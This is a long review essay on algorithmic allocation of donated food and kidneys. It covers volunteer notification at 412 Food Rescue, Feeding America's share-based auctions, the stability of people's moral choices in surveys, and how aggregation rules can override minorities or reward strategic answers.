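Much of the later research with 412 Food Rescue has dealt with getting someone to make each trip, a problem the replay left out. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes two systems. One works out a general schedule for notifying volunteers about trips, and the charity adopted its recommendations. The other picks the volunteers most likely to accept a particular trip. On past data, it raised the hit ratio, roughly the share of trips where the volunteer who claimed the trip was among those it notified, from 44 to 73 per cent. In a randomised trial, trips were significantly more likely to be claimed when the algorithm chose whom to notify.

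This is stronger evidence than any available for the matching vote, because the trial involved real trips and a control group. But an algorithm designed to find the people most likely to volunteer can leave areas with few volunteers underserved. Tang and colleagues report that under such algorithms, almost 90 per cent of trips in areas such as downtown were completed, compared with only 40 per cent in some outer suburbs.

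Tang and colleagues propose giving each region its own budget of notifications. Suppose the app may notify an average of 100 volunteers per trip, and four in five trips are downtown and the rest suburban. It could notify 75 people about each downtown trip and 200 about each suburban one, which still averages 100. But volunteers may stop responding if they get too many messages, or lose interest if they get none. The researchers therefore treat each volunteer as either active or inactive, with chances of switching that depend on whether the app contacts her. They then calculate which budgets lead to the most completed trips in the long run. Their method beat simpler ones on simulated and real data.

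The charity also uses a language model to process volunteers' written feedback after trips. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a tool that sorts this feedback and suggests which donors and recipients staff should contact about problems. The tool could eventually supply a matching system with information that census tables lack, such as which charities are often closed when drivers arrive.

These tools all take the destination as given, without stakeholder input on how to balance need against distance, but they still affect who eats. If stakeholders vote to send more food to outer neighbourhoods and the app can't find drivers for those trips, the extra food won't get there.

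### A stated rule in Indiana

Alexandros Psomas, a member of the WeBuildAI team, later helped build a food-matching system that does decide real cases, and it doesn't use stakeholders' votes either. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes a programme in Indiana for truck drivers whose loads a store has rejected. An employee used to match each load with a food bank by hand, and a few food banks got most of the food, much as in Pittsburgh. The automated system started operating in April 2024.

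The system finds the food bank nearest to the driver's starting point and the one nearest to her destination, and picks whichever has so far received less food per person it serves. The food bank's representative gets a text message and can accept or refuse the donation. After a refusal, the system tries another food bank, and after five refusals it passes the case to a person.

Mertzanidis and colleagues prove that no driver will travel more than three times the length of her shortest possible route through a food bank. If the algorithm picks the food bank nearest to her starting point, she can at worst drive there and back, then go straight to her destination. Each of these three legs is no longer than her shortest route through a food bank, so the total is at most three times that route. The same argument works in reverse for the food bank nearest to her destination. They also prove that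 any algorithm with a better guarantee on distance must give up any meaningful guarantee of fairness in some cases. In simulations of Indiana, drivers went only 12 per cent further than necessary on average, and the amount of food per person soon became almost equal across food banks.

The designers themselves chose to measure fairness per food-insecure person, which avoids treating a tiny charity and a large one alike. Stakeholders in Pittsburgh might have wanted to give poorer areas more than an equal share, but a rule that equalises food per person doesn't allow that. The rule also assumes that a pound of food is worth the same to everyone. A food bank with a warehouse full of potatoes can refuse another truckload, but it can't tell the system how much more it would value a load of milk.

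## How do food banks express their needs by bidding?

Feeding America, a nonprofit that supplies a nationwide network of US food banks, once had the same trouble with potatoes on a much larger scale. Since 2005 it has let food banks bid for truckloads of donated food with an artificial currency. Unlike the surveys behind the three prototypes, this way of eliciting preferences forces a trade-off, because a food bank that bids high for one load has less to spend on the next.

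### Waiting in turn

*How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the bidding system, which Prendergast helped design, and the queue it replaced. Feeding America used to rank food banks by how much food each had received relative to its *Goal Factor*, a measure based roughly on the number of poor people in its area. When a donor offered a truckload, Feeding America called the food bank at the front of the queue, which had four to six hours to accept or refuse. A refused load still counted as food received, because donors wanted their warehouses cleared quickly.

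As its designers intended, the queue gave a food bank with a 1 per cent higher Goal Factor 1.01 per cent more pounds of food. But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest, so it offered potatoes to the food bank in Idaho, which already had a warehouse full of them.

Before the present system, food banks often accepted loads that others could have used better. In *Choice by Design*, Altmann estimates that they were about three times as willing to accept a load as they are now, because they didn't know when the next offer would come. If food banks kept refusing a load, only about ten could consider it before it went back to the donor.

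### Bidding with shares

Under the new method, called the Choice System, Feeding America gives each food bank a budget of *shares* in proportion to its Goal Factor. Food banks can't exchange shares for money. Bidding with real money would have favoured food banks that are good at raising funds, which are often not in the poorest areas.

Auctions take place twice each weekday. Food banks submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins the load and pays what it bid. At midnight Feeding America divides the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again by Goal Factor. Unspent shares keep their value, so a food bank can save up.

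Food banks can bid as low as −2,000 shares for loads they don't much want to collect and store. A winner with a negative bid receives shares for taking the load. Food banks with a Goal Factor below the median can borrow enough shares to bid for a highly desired load. The loan is interest-free, but at least half of the shares they receive each night go towards repaying it.

In this invented example, the three food banks in a network bid on three truckloads, one each of cereal, canned vegetables and soda. The winning bids are in bold.

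| Food bank | Share of total need | Balance | Cereal | Vegetables | Soda | Balance after midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50% | 20,000 | **9,000** | no bid | no bid | 15,500 |
| River | 30% | 12,000 | 6,000 | 200 | **−500** | 15,200 |
| Hill | 20% | 8,000 | 4,000 | **500** | −1,000 | 9,300 |

North pays 9,000 shares for the cereal and Hill pays 500 for the vegetables. River asks for less compensation than Hill to take the soda, so it gets the soda and 500 shares. The three have spent a net 9,000 shares, so at midnight North gets 4,500 of them, River 2,700 and Hill 1,800. Feeding America doesn't need to know whether North already has a warehouse full of vegetables.

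North recovers half of what it spent, so the cereal costs it less than the price it paid. In a real network of about 200 food banks, even a large one would recover only a small fraction of its spending.

Hill could have won the cereal by borrowing 2,000 shares and bidding 10,000. That would have used up its savings, and it would have had to give up at least half of its nightly shares until it repaid the loan.

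### The fear for small food banks

The committee that designed the system had eight food bank directors, three Feeding America staff and four academics from the University of Chicago, and it met for over a year. Many directors distrusted markets, and one of them, John Arnold of western Michigan, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." Most of the objections turned out to be practical. Directors feared that the details of a market would favour large food banks with dozens of staff over those with only a few.

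| Worry | Response | Use up to 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Large food banks could watch an auction and outbid others at the last moment | Sealed bids, with loads listed at least two hours ahead | Every auction |
| A small food bank can't use a whole truckload | Several food banks can bid together and split the load | 1.2 to 2% of winning bids |
| A small food bank can't afford the best loads | Credit | About 11% of winning bids from 2008 |
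| Staff may find online bidding intimidating | A three-month rehearsal, and the option of letting a Feeding America employee bid | Employees bid only while directors were on holiday |
| The Goal Factor misses some hardship, such as a factory closure | Appeals to a committee of three food bank directors | No appeals |

Directors also worried that the food banks with the most local donors would win all the best food. Prendergast (2016), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, a draft of a later article, recalls how redistributing spent shares at midnight eased this concern. One director was delighted to realise that if Los Angeles spent a huge number of shares on a truckload of frozen chicken, the other food banks would get those shares that night. The food banks then voted on the proposal, and it passed easily.

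Prendergast takes the lack of appeals as a sign that small food banks were content, which is plausible, but directors may also have hesitated to ask three colleagues for a bigger budget. The heavy use of credit is better evidence, because it shows that small food banks were competing for expensive loads. Arnold himself became one of the system's most enthusiastic users and bought mostly cheap food.

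### What changed

Prices soon showed that it had been a mistake to treat all pounds of food as equal. Between 2005 and 2011, cereal, pasta and diapers cost over three times as much per pound as the median product, while fresh produce cost 7.7 per cent as much. A food bank could get 49 pounds of produce for the price of one pound of cereal. Produce prices were low because food banks already received so much of it from other donors that an extra load was of little use to them.

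The supply of food also grew. Feeding America had allocated 200 to 220 million pounds a year through the queue, and the total rose by over 50 million pounds in the first year of bidding. With so many potential takers, Feeding America could accept donations it might previously have turned down for fear of not placing them in time. Food banks could also auction food they had received from other sources and keep most of the shares paid for it. These sales added about 12 million pounds a year. Prendergast acknowledges that some of the extra food would probably have reached charities anyway.

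Food banks with few other sources of food gained most. Prendergast identifies them as those that bought relatively more of the cheaper foods. They received 66 per cent more cheap food and 10 per cent more expensive food than under the queue. They could get more of both because better-supplied food banks left many of their shares unspent, which kept prices down. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) reports that small food banks obtained 72 per cent more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutritional quality. Prendergast estimates that the reallocation raised the food's value by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year.

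Altmann, who wasn't on the design committee, reached a similar conclusion from the bids that 165 food banks made between 2014 and 2017. He used the bids to estimate each food bank's needs and then simulated the old queue. The gain from bidding was equivalent to a 32.7 per cent increase in the amount of food. On average, 87.9 per cent of food banks were better off, and none was significantly worse off.

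Only 36 per cent of this gain came from letting food banks show how strongly they wanted a load. Another 48 per cent came from offering many loads at once, so that food banks could see the day's choices before committing. Most food charities, like 412 Food Rescue, place each donation as it arrives. Those that could safely wait a few hours might get much of the benefit by offering donations together, without an artificial currency.

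Both economists judge the value of food by what food banks bid for it. To add up gains across food banks, Altmann also has to assume how much a share is worth to each of them, which can't be worked out from the bids alone. The finding that most food banks were better off depends less on this assumption, because it compares each food bank only with itself.

### The system in 2025 and 2026

Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports that the auctions were still running twice a day in late 2025. KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) follows Daryle Bascom, who bids for a food bank in Missouri. A government shutdown had disrupted programmes that supply baby formula, and food banks across the country were looking for some. Bascom won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares, but a food bank in New York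 won the formula with a bid of 40,000 shares, more than his entire balance.

Between 2005 and 2011, baby food had been cheaper per pound than snacks. Fixed weights based on those years would not have reflected the sudden shortage, but the bids did at once.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) points out that food banks spend only a small part of their shares each day and save the rest for times when other donations are scarce. Prendergast argues that the currency works because food banks take part indefinitely and new food arrives every day, so a bidder who loses can usually wait for something else. A patient who needs a kidney may not be able to wait, and would have no reason to save currency for another after a successful transplant.

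The system handles less food than it once did. Feeding America's *The CHOICE System* (2024) reports 200 participating food banks and 136 million pounds of food in 2021, compared with the roughly 300 million pounds a year that Prendergast described in 2017. Part of the fall is because Feeding America removed fresh produce from the auctions, as it spoils too quickly. Produce made up about 30 per cent of the food in Altmann's data. The wider network has kept growing, and in 2026 Feeding America put it at over 250 food banks and 60,000 partner agencies.

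### Saying yes or no in Australia

Walsh (2014), in *Allocation in Practice*, explains that food arrives throughout the day, and a food bank has to give it away before knowing what will come next. Researchers working with Foodbank Australia studied a simpler way for charities to express their needs, called the *Like* mechanism. Each charity says only whether it wants an item, and a random draw decides among those that do.

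Aleksandrov, Aziz and colleagues (2015) prove in *Online Fair Division* that no charity can gain by misstating what it wants under this mechanism. But an unlucky charity could lose every draw, and the people it serves would go without food that night. *Balanced Like* therefore limits each draw to the interested charities that have received the fewest items so far. If charities either want an item or don't, each will get at most one fewer of the items it wants than any other charity gets.

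This protection gives charities a reason to be less honest. Suppose three items arrive one at a time. Charity 1 wants all of them, charity 2 wants the first and third, and charity 3 wants only the second. If all three answer honestly, charity 1 can expect 1.125 items. If charity 1 pretends not to want the first item, charity 2 gets it and loses its priority for the third, so charity 1 can expect 1.25. But charity 1 could plan this only if it knew which items were coming and what the other charities wanted.

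A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how much a charity wants an item. A charity that accepts bread it could have done without may lose its chance at meat it badly needs, because it has already received an item. The Indiana system has the same weakness. With shares, a charity could pass up the bread and save its shares for the meat.

By 2015 the Australian team had built an app for collecting and delivering food and was only beginning to work on how to divide it. *Online fair division with arbitrary entitlements* (2023) extends the model to charities entitled to different amounts, much as food banks in the United States have different budgets.

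### Who gets how many shares

In the example with three food banks, Hill offered half its balance for the cereal and lost to North, which offered 45 per cent of its own. The bids show what each food bank would give up for the cereal, but North won because it had a larger budget. The fairness of that result depends on whether North really serves two and a half times as much need as Hill, which can't be determined from the bids.

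Feeding America measures need with the Goal Factor. In Prendergast's description, a person below the poverty line counts 0.73, a person with an income of up to 185 per cent of that line counts 0.22, and anyone else counts 0.05. These weights reflect how often each group uses food pantries and soup kitchens, so a group that needs help but seldom asks for it counts for less.

The formula also ignores how much food each area gets from local donors. The design committee knew that this mattered, but it found exceptions to every statistical measure it considered, and the directors firmly opposed basing budgets on past purchases. *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) suggests that Feeding America could also auction large mixed assortments, which might appeal to food banks that have few local donors and are less particular about what they get. These food banks would then get more food for their shares,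 without anyone having to measure local donations.

Food banks bid on behalf of the people who eat the food. *Mechanism Design with Delegated Bidding* (2024) points out that a food bank has to express the needs of everyone it serves in a single number, even if some want the load and others have no use for it. The people it serves don't set the Goal Factor, but a survey or vote like the one in Pittsburgh could let them and other stakeholders say how much more a very poor household should count than a slightly better-off one. Food banks could still bid for cereal or baby formula according to what they had in stock.

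## Do people's answers reflect settled moral views?

The prototypes assume that each person's answers reflect a stable ranking plus some random noise. If so, someone who favours one patient today will favour her next week too, and a question that forces a choice reveals a preference the person already had. The vehicle and food prototypes, and one version of the kidney prototype, also assume that a weighted sum of features can describe the ranking. Researchers have tested these assumptions mainly with kidney dilemmas. People's answers are largely stable when one patient has a clearly stronger claim, but much less stable in close cases.

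### The same question on different days

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports two studies in which people answered 60 kidney questions a day on up to ten weekdays. Six of the questions were the same every day. The researchers meant three of these to be easy and three to be hard, and shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in the other, all of whom gave at least 300 answers.

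In one hard question, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years for a kidney. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one dependent and had waited seven. B was heavier but could work longer hours. Participants chose A 63 per cent of the time.

The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that favoured the patient she chose more often. Someone who chose patient A 16 times out of 20 would have a stability of 80 per cent.

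| | Questions meant to be easy | Questions meant to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Study of 19 people | 99.0 to 99.5% | 89.7 to 95.3% |
| Study of 52 people | 99.0 to 99.6% | 85.8 to 87.9% |

Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six questions.

Inconsistent answers limit how accurate any preference model can be. If a person picks A 86 times in 100, a model can do no better than predict A every time, and it will be wrong 14 times. The true limit is probably a little lower, because stability measured over 20 answers tends to be too high. Someone who tossed a coin each time would average about 59 per cent rather than 50. A survey that asks each question once, as the kidney prototype's did, would about one time in seven record the less common answer of the person who usually picks A. Some of the wrong predictions by the food prototype's learned models may also come from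 participants' inconsistency.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the larger study, people had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. On all three hard questions, people took longer when they gave their less common answer than when they gave their usual one (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case). The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either, since the patients differed on all five features in one of the easy questions as well as in the hard ones.

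People were most likely to change their answer to a repeated question when the weights fitted to their answers gave the two patients similar scores. Some of this link was inevitable because the researchers fitted the weights partly to the repeated answers, but the repeated questions were a minority of the data.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each day's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 per cent of pairs on average, compared with about 74 per cent for models of two different people. These figures don't measure how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the comparison between people used all of each person's answers, while the daily models had at most 60 answers each. When the researchers generated answers from a rule that never changed,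 the daily models matched on only about 88 per cent of pairs. More than half of the apparent change in a person's answers from day to day could therefore come from fitting models to too few answers.

Participants also had nothing at stake. Doctors or kidney patients might have firmer views.

### When people would rather toss a coin

A person who picks one patient on Monday and the other on Tuesday may think that the two have equal claims. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) let some participants say so. About 60 people answered 15 questions, choosing between two patients each time. A group of similar size answered the same questions but could also choose to "flip a coin", and did so 30 per cent of the time.

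On one question, the group that had to pick a patient split 54 to 6. In the group that could also choose a coin toss, 22 people picked the more popular patient, five picked the other and 35 chose the coin toss. A Bradley-Terry model like the kidney prototype's, fitted to the first group's answers, would give the more popular patient nine times the other's score, even though most people who could choose a coin toss did so.

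Many of the people who chose a coin toss, however, probably leaned towards one patient but didn't want that to decide who got the kidney. Across all 15 questions, the forced group chose the more popular patient 83 per cent of the time. In the other group, that patient's share was 89 per cent if the coin tosses are ignored and 77 per cent if they are split equally between the patients. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have tossed a coin chose the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time when they had to choose.

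Allowing people to express indecision could in principle change who wins. McElfresh and colleagues give a hypothetical vote in which X wins by 10 to 6 when everyone must choose, but Y wins by 5 to 4 when people can decline and seven do. This didn't happen in their data, where the same patient led on every question whether or not participants could decline.

In a larger study, the researchers compared five explanations of why people toss the coin. Each participant answered 40 questions about randomly generated patients, and 106 people used the coin at least once. The researchers fitted each explanation to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. The last column shows the probability each explanation typically gave to the person's chosen answer. Guessing among the three options would give 33 per cent.

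| A person tosses a coin when | Best model for | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| the patients' claims are too similar | 29 people | 43% |
| the patients' claims are too different | 11 people | 41% |
| neither patient has a strong enough claim | 8 people | 41% |
| both patients have strong claims | 22 people | 44% |
| neither patient is clearly better on every feature | nobody | 39% |

A neural network was best for another 30 people. For the typical person, though, it did slightly worse than guessing, probably because 20 answers were too few to train it. A standard choice model was best for five people, and random choice was best for one.

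No explanation wins clearly, and with only 20 test answers per person, small differences could easily be due to chance. Still, similarity alone doesn't seem to explain everyone's indecision. This matters for how an algorithm should respond. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims may not mind which of them a formula picks, while someone who thinks both have very strong claims may want a lottery. Language models seldom choose the coin toss even when they can, as Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Gets the Kidney?*

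In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) similarly distinguish indifference from conflict. A person is indifferent when nothing she cares about separates the options, and conflicted when things she cares about strongly favour different ones. They looked for signs of indecision in 20 interviews that Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) had conducted for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Eighteen of the 20 people hedged, went back and forth or otherwise showed difficulty in at least one of three kidney dilemmas. One chose a patient with a dependent over a patient who would live longer, then said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," but a survey would have recorded only the choice.

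Hedging is a weaker sign of indecision than asking for a coin toss. The interviewers also deliberately chose difficult dilemmas, so the figure of 18 in 20 doesn't show how often people struggle with ordinary ones.

### What a weighted sum can't express

The interviews also show that half of the participants made decisions using cut-offs or other rules that don't fit a weighted sum. Some, for instance, cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many.

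Suppose someone gives a patient 10 points for having any dependents and 1 point for every year of life gained.

| Question | Patient A | Patient B | Points | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 dependent, 10 years | No dependents, 15 years | 20 to 15 | A |
| 2 | 2 dependents, 10 years | 1 dependent, 15 years | 20 to 25 | B |

In both questions, A has one more dependent than B and would gain five fewer years. A weighted sum compares patients only by these differences, so it favours the same patient both times, whatever the weights. It will get one of the two answers wrong, and asking more questions can't fix this.

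Designers could fix this example by recording dependents as yes or no. But some participants also changed how much a feature counted depending on the others. Two said that a patient's children matter only if the children are young or the patient is, so the weight for dependents would have to vary with age. The philosopher Shelly Kagan questioned the assumption behind weighted sums in his 1988 article "The Additive Fallacy", arguing that the weight of one moral consideration can depend on the others.

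People also used different strategies for hard choices. Some let a single feature decide, while others counted points in each patient's favour. One participant looked first at years of life gained and turned to dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and there are three patients:

- A would gain 20 years and has no dependents
- B would gain 16 years and has one dependent
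- C would gain 12 years and has two dependents.

This rule picks B over A and C over B, because the years in each pair are close and the number of dependents determines the choice. But it picks A over C, because eight years is too large a gap. These choices are circular, so no formula that gives each patient a single score can reproduce them. One could reasonably call the circularity a mistake that a good policy should correct, but when a fitted formula corrects it, nobody asks the person which of the three choices she would give up.

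A weighted sum has some merit as a description of how people think, though. When Keswani and colleagues showed participants five strategies, many said that weighting the features and adding them up was closest to their own. They could say which features mattered more but couldn't give exact weights.

### Do richer models help?

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built models that can represent cut-offs and shifting weights. The models first transform each feature, for instance by treating all numbers of dependents above zero as nearly the same, and then add up the results. One feature can also change how another counts.

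The researchers tested these models on data from the two stability studies and on simulated people who followed rules like those in the interviews. The table shows how many answers each kind of model predicted correctly, counting only answers that were not used in training.

| | First stability study | Second stability study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
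| Richer model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The richer models did clearly better when people followed such rules, but hardly better on real answers. People's inconsistency limits accuracy, so there may have been little room for improvement. Randomly chosen pairs of patients may also rarely test a cut-off as directly as the two questions about dependents above do.

A better argument for the richer models is that people can read them. In the model fitted to one real participant, a first dependent mattered much more than a second, and years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents. This model predicted 78 per cent of the participant's answers, against 76 per cent for the weighted sum. The participant could read these rules and say whether they were right. Until someone asks them, the small gain in accuracy is only weak evidence that the model matches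 their reasoning. The richer models still give each patient a single score, so they can't reproduce the circular choices.

### Preferences about the overall pattern

Flanigan and Si show that questions about single decisions can miss moral views about how a rule distributes things overall. Their argument applies easily to food. Suppose a volunteer wants North pantry to get 55 per cent of donations and South pantry 45 per cent. Two equal donations arrive, and she judges the result by how many percentage points the worse-off pantry falls short of its target.

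| Donations | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|
| Both to North | 45 points (South) |
| Both to South | 55 points (North) |
| One to each | 5 points (North) |

In a survey, she chooses where to send one donation at a time, without knowing where the other will go. If the other goes to South, sending this one to North cuts the shortfall by 50 points, from 55 to 5. If the other goes to North, sending this one to South cuts it by only 40. If she thinks both are equally likely, she will answer "North" for each donation. A model based on her answers sends both to North, which is almost the worst result by her own standard.

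The food prototype partly avoids this problem because its features include the donations each charity has recently received. Once one charity has received a load, a participant can favour another for the next one. The kidney survey had no such feature, so a participant could not say that older patients should get a reasonable share of the kidneys overall.

### Choosing the next question

In *active learning*, a computer uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question likely to be most informative, rather than asking questions at random. If a driver has always picked the nearer of two charities, for example, there is little point in asking her about another pair that differs only in distance.

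Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this on simulated people whose true preferences they knew. Active learning did better than random questions while preferences stayed the same and a weighted sum described them correctly. When there were ten features and the simulated person changed her priorities after 20 or 30 questions, active learning often did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse. The computer had chosen its earlier questions to suit her old priorities. Active learning also lost most of its advantage when people's reasoning differed greatly from a weighted sum, or when their weights varied a lot from one question to the next.

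A more basic difficulty is that, in the stability studies, people were least consistent when answering questions about closely matched patients. These questions are also the most informative, because they show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

Letting people say they can't decide may help. Flanigan and Si simulated people who felt conflicted or indifferent about some questions. Forcing them to answer caused modest errors by some measures and large ones by others, depending partly on how they chose when undecided. When they could report their indecision, the computer needed considerably fewer questions, because each report showed that the options were closely balanced or that neither mattered much. But the simulated people reported indecision exactly as the researchers' model specified. Real people seem to report it for various reasons, so the benefit may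 be smaller in practice.

### Does the noise cancel out?

An allocation system needs the combined view of a group, so inconsistent individuals may not matter much if their errors cancel. Suppose 60 out of 100 people usually favour patient A, 40 usually favour B, and everyone gives the opposite answer 14 per cent of the time. A then gets about 57 votes (60 × 0.86 + 40 × 0.14), which is a smaller majority but still a majority.

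But this works only if people waver about equally on both sides. If A's supporters give the opposite answer 30 per cent of the time and B's supporters only 5 per cent, A gets 60 × 0.70 + 40 × 0.05 = 44 votes, and B wins. Adding more people would make this wrong result more certain.

There is little direct evidence about which situation is more common. On one question in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, option A received 52.9 per cent of the answers, but people were only 86.4 per cent stable. The paper warns that this instability makes A's lead uncertain. With 52 participants, though, such a narrow lead would be uncertain even if everyone had answered consistently. The researchers did not examine whether the group's overall choices changed from day to day, which would be a more direct test.

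The coin tosses give some reason for doubt. When people had to choose, those who would have tossed a coin seem to have favoured the more popular patient, which made that patient's lead larger than an equal split would have. Averaging also won't cancel errors that most people's formulas share. If most people care only whether a patient has any dependents, the average of a million weighted sums will still give extra credit for a second and third dependent.

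### Would discussion settle people's views?

People may also answer inconsistently because they haven't made up their minds when they are surveyed. Four of the 20 interview participants changed their opinions while explaining them. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, but later used them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. In the food prototype, writing a rule by hand also changed some participants' views.

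These examples show that reflection can change people's answers, but they don't show whether the new answers last. Practice alone may not make answers consistent, since people in the stability studies judged hundreds of dilemmas and still answered the hard ones inconsistently.

Keswani and colleagues suggest learning from citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of people discuss a policy and try to agree on it. Their interviews were one-to-one, so they don't show how group discussion would affect people's answers. Researchers could give two groups the same dilemmas, let only one group discuss them, and then question both groups several more times over the following weeks. If discussion settles people's views, the group that talked should change its answers less often. But people who have persuaded one another may all make the same mistakes, so the researchers would also have to check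 for those.

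## Does aggregation override minorities or reward strategic answers?

Averaging people's weight vectors can override minorities, by letting a majority win nearly every dispute, and can reward strategic answers, by letting one person with extreme weights outvote everyone else. Researchers have proposed fairer rules, but many of them let a minority win some decisions and lose others, which suits allocating donated food much better than allocating kidneys.

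### Two opposite failures

Suppose 60 volunteers care only whether a charity is near the donor, and 40 care only whether its neighbourhood is poor. Everyone gives a weight of 1 to one feature and 0 to the other, and the algorithm records both features as yes or no. The averaged model gives a weight of 0.6 to being near the donor and 0.4 to being in a poor area. Whenever a nearby charity in a richer area competes with a distant one in a poor area, the nearby one wins, against the preference of the 40 volunteers.

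Suppose three people give a single feature weights of 1, 1 and −5. The mean is −1, so the third person overrules the other two.

Designers can prevent the second failure by rescaling everyone's weight vector to the same length. The three weights become 1, 1 and −1, and the majority wins. But this doesn't help the 40 volunteers, whose vectors were already the same length as everyone else's. The vehicle prototype averages the vectors without rescaling them, so both failures can occur.

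### How often the minority wins

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed the vehicle prototype's averaging method. They imagined a majority and a minority, with each group's members sharing one weight vector and all vectors having the same length. They then asked how often the minority wins when the two groups disagree on a comparison.

Each group's weight vector can be drawn as an arrow. Two groups whose arrows point the same way agree on every comparison. They disagree on half of all comparisons if the arrows are at 90 degrees, and on all of them if the arrows point in opposite directions. These figures assume the difference between two alternatives is equally likely to point in any direction, which can be roughly true for features that vary by degree but not for yes-or-no features.

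Suppose 70 volunteers care only about distance and 30 only about poverty, and both features now vary by degree. A dispute arises when one charity is nearer and the other is in a poorer area. The averaged weights are 0.7 for distance and 0.3 for poverty, so the charity in the poorer area wins only if the difference in poverty is more than 2.33 times the difference in distance, measured in comparable units. This happens in about 26 per cent of disputes, slightly less than the minority's 30 per cent share of the volunteers.

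The formula that Feffer and colleagues derived gives these results for a 30 per cent minority:

| Angle between the groups | Comparisons they dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority wins a smaller share of disputes as the number of disputes grows, because opposing weights cancel out and the resulting average mostly reflects the majority's preferences.

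### When people misstate their preferences

Feffer and colleagues next let each group report any weight vector of the standard length. In the example, the majority can pretend to dislike poor neighbourhoods by reporting weights of 0.90 for distance and −0.43 for poverty. The average weight on poverty is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, or about zero, so poverty has almost no effect on the averaged model's decisions and the minority loses every dispute.

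The minority can't counter this, because it already puts all its weight on poverty. Neither group can do better by changing only its own answers, a situation game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever such an equilibrium exists, the majority gets exactly the rule it wants.

With a 30 per cent minority, no equilibrium exists if the groups are about 155 degrees or more apart. With a 45 per cent minority, the threshold is about 125 degrees. Each group would then always have a reason to change its answers in response to the other's. The researchers also argue, less formally, that members don't need to conspire, because anyone who knows the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average has a reason to exaggerate.

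Lee and colleagues, by contrast, argued that it is "virtually impossible" to benefit from answering strategically in the food prototype, because each person's model affects so many unpredictable decisions. They added that someone should test this in the real world.

Their argument works well against a person who wants to influence one particular donation, but less well against someone who wants to push the whole rule in one direction, because she doesn't need to predict individual decisions. One participant worked at a food pantry in a neighbourhood with a 53 per cent poverty rate. If she had put all her weight on poverty, her model would have ranked her own pantry near the top for almost every donation. Answering strategically is more tempting when the rule is used repeatedly, since even a small advantage adds up.

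The food prototype's main protection is that she has only about 3 of the 100 votes. If her exaggeration moved the pantry from 40th to first place among 100 charities in her model's ranking, the pantry would gain 39 × 3 = 117 points out of a possible 9,900. That could decide a close contest but not many others, and her exaggeration would also help charities in equally poor areas. The three staff members, who have 46 votes between them, could change the result far more if they coordinated.

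Feffer and colleagues' result is more relevant when many people want the same change, know roughly what others want and can control the weights the computer assigns them. Visitors to Moral Machine had little reason to answer strategically, because the website didn't control any cars. If a regulator announced that a new survey would set the rules for vehicles, a motoring organisation could tell its members how to answer. In the survey on lung allocation, some participants gave extreme answers about urgency and survival. Extreme answers pull an average further than moderate ones, and the organisers can't tell from the numbers alone whether those answers are sincere.

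### Medians and random voters

Extreme answers have little effect on a median. The median of 1, 1 and −5 is 1, and it would still be 1 if the third person answered −500. Designers can take the median of each weight separately, and in the two-group model nobody then gains by lying, as they could under averaging. But with 70 volunteers who care about distance and 30 who care about poverty, the median weights are 1 and 0. The majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest, so the median overrides minorities more than averaging does.

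Designers could instead pick one person at random for each case and use that person's model, a method called *random dictatorship*. Lying can't help, because a person's answers matter only if she is picked, and then she wants them to be accurate. A 30 per cent minority has a 30 per cent chance of deciding each case, so it wins 30 per cent of disputes on average. Freedman's *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* uses a related method, drawing random weights for each pair instead of giving every patient one fixed score.

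How often the draw takes place matters a great deal. A single draw for a whole fleet of cars would give a 30 per cent minority either complete control or none. A new draw for each case shares control over time, but a very unusual opinion may determine the outcome of any one case. If one respondent in 1,000 would save a cat rather than a child, that opinion would determine the outcome of about one such crash in 1,000. Feffer and colleagues report that economists have long criticised the method for leaving too much to chance and ignoring everyone who isn't picked.

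### A fairer set of fixed weights

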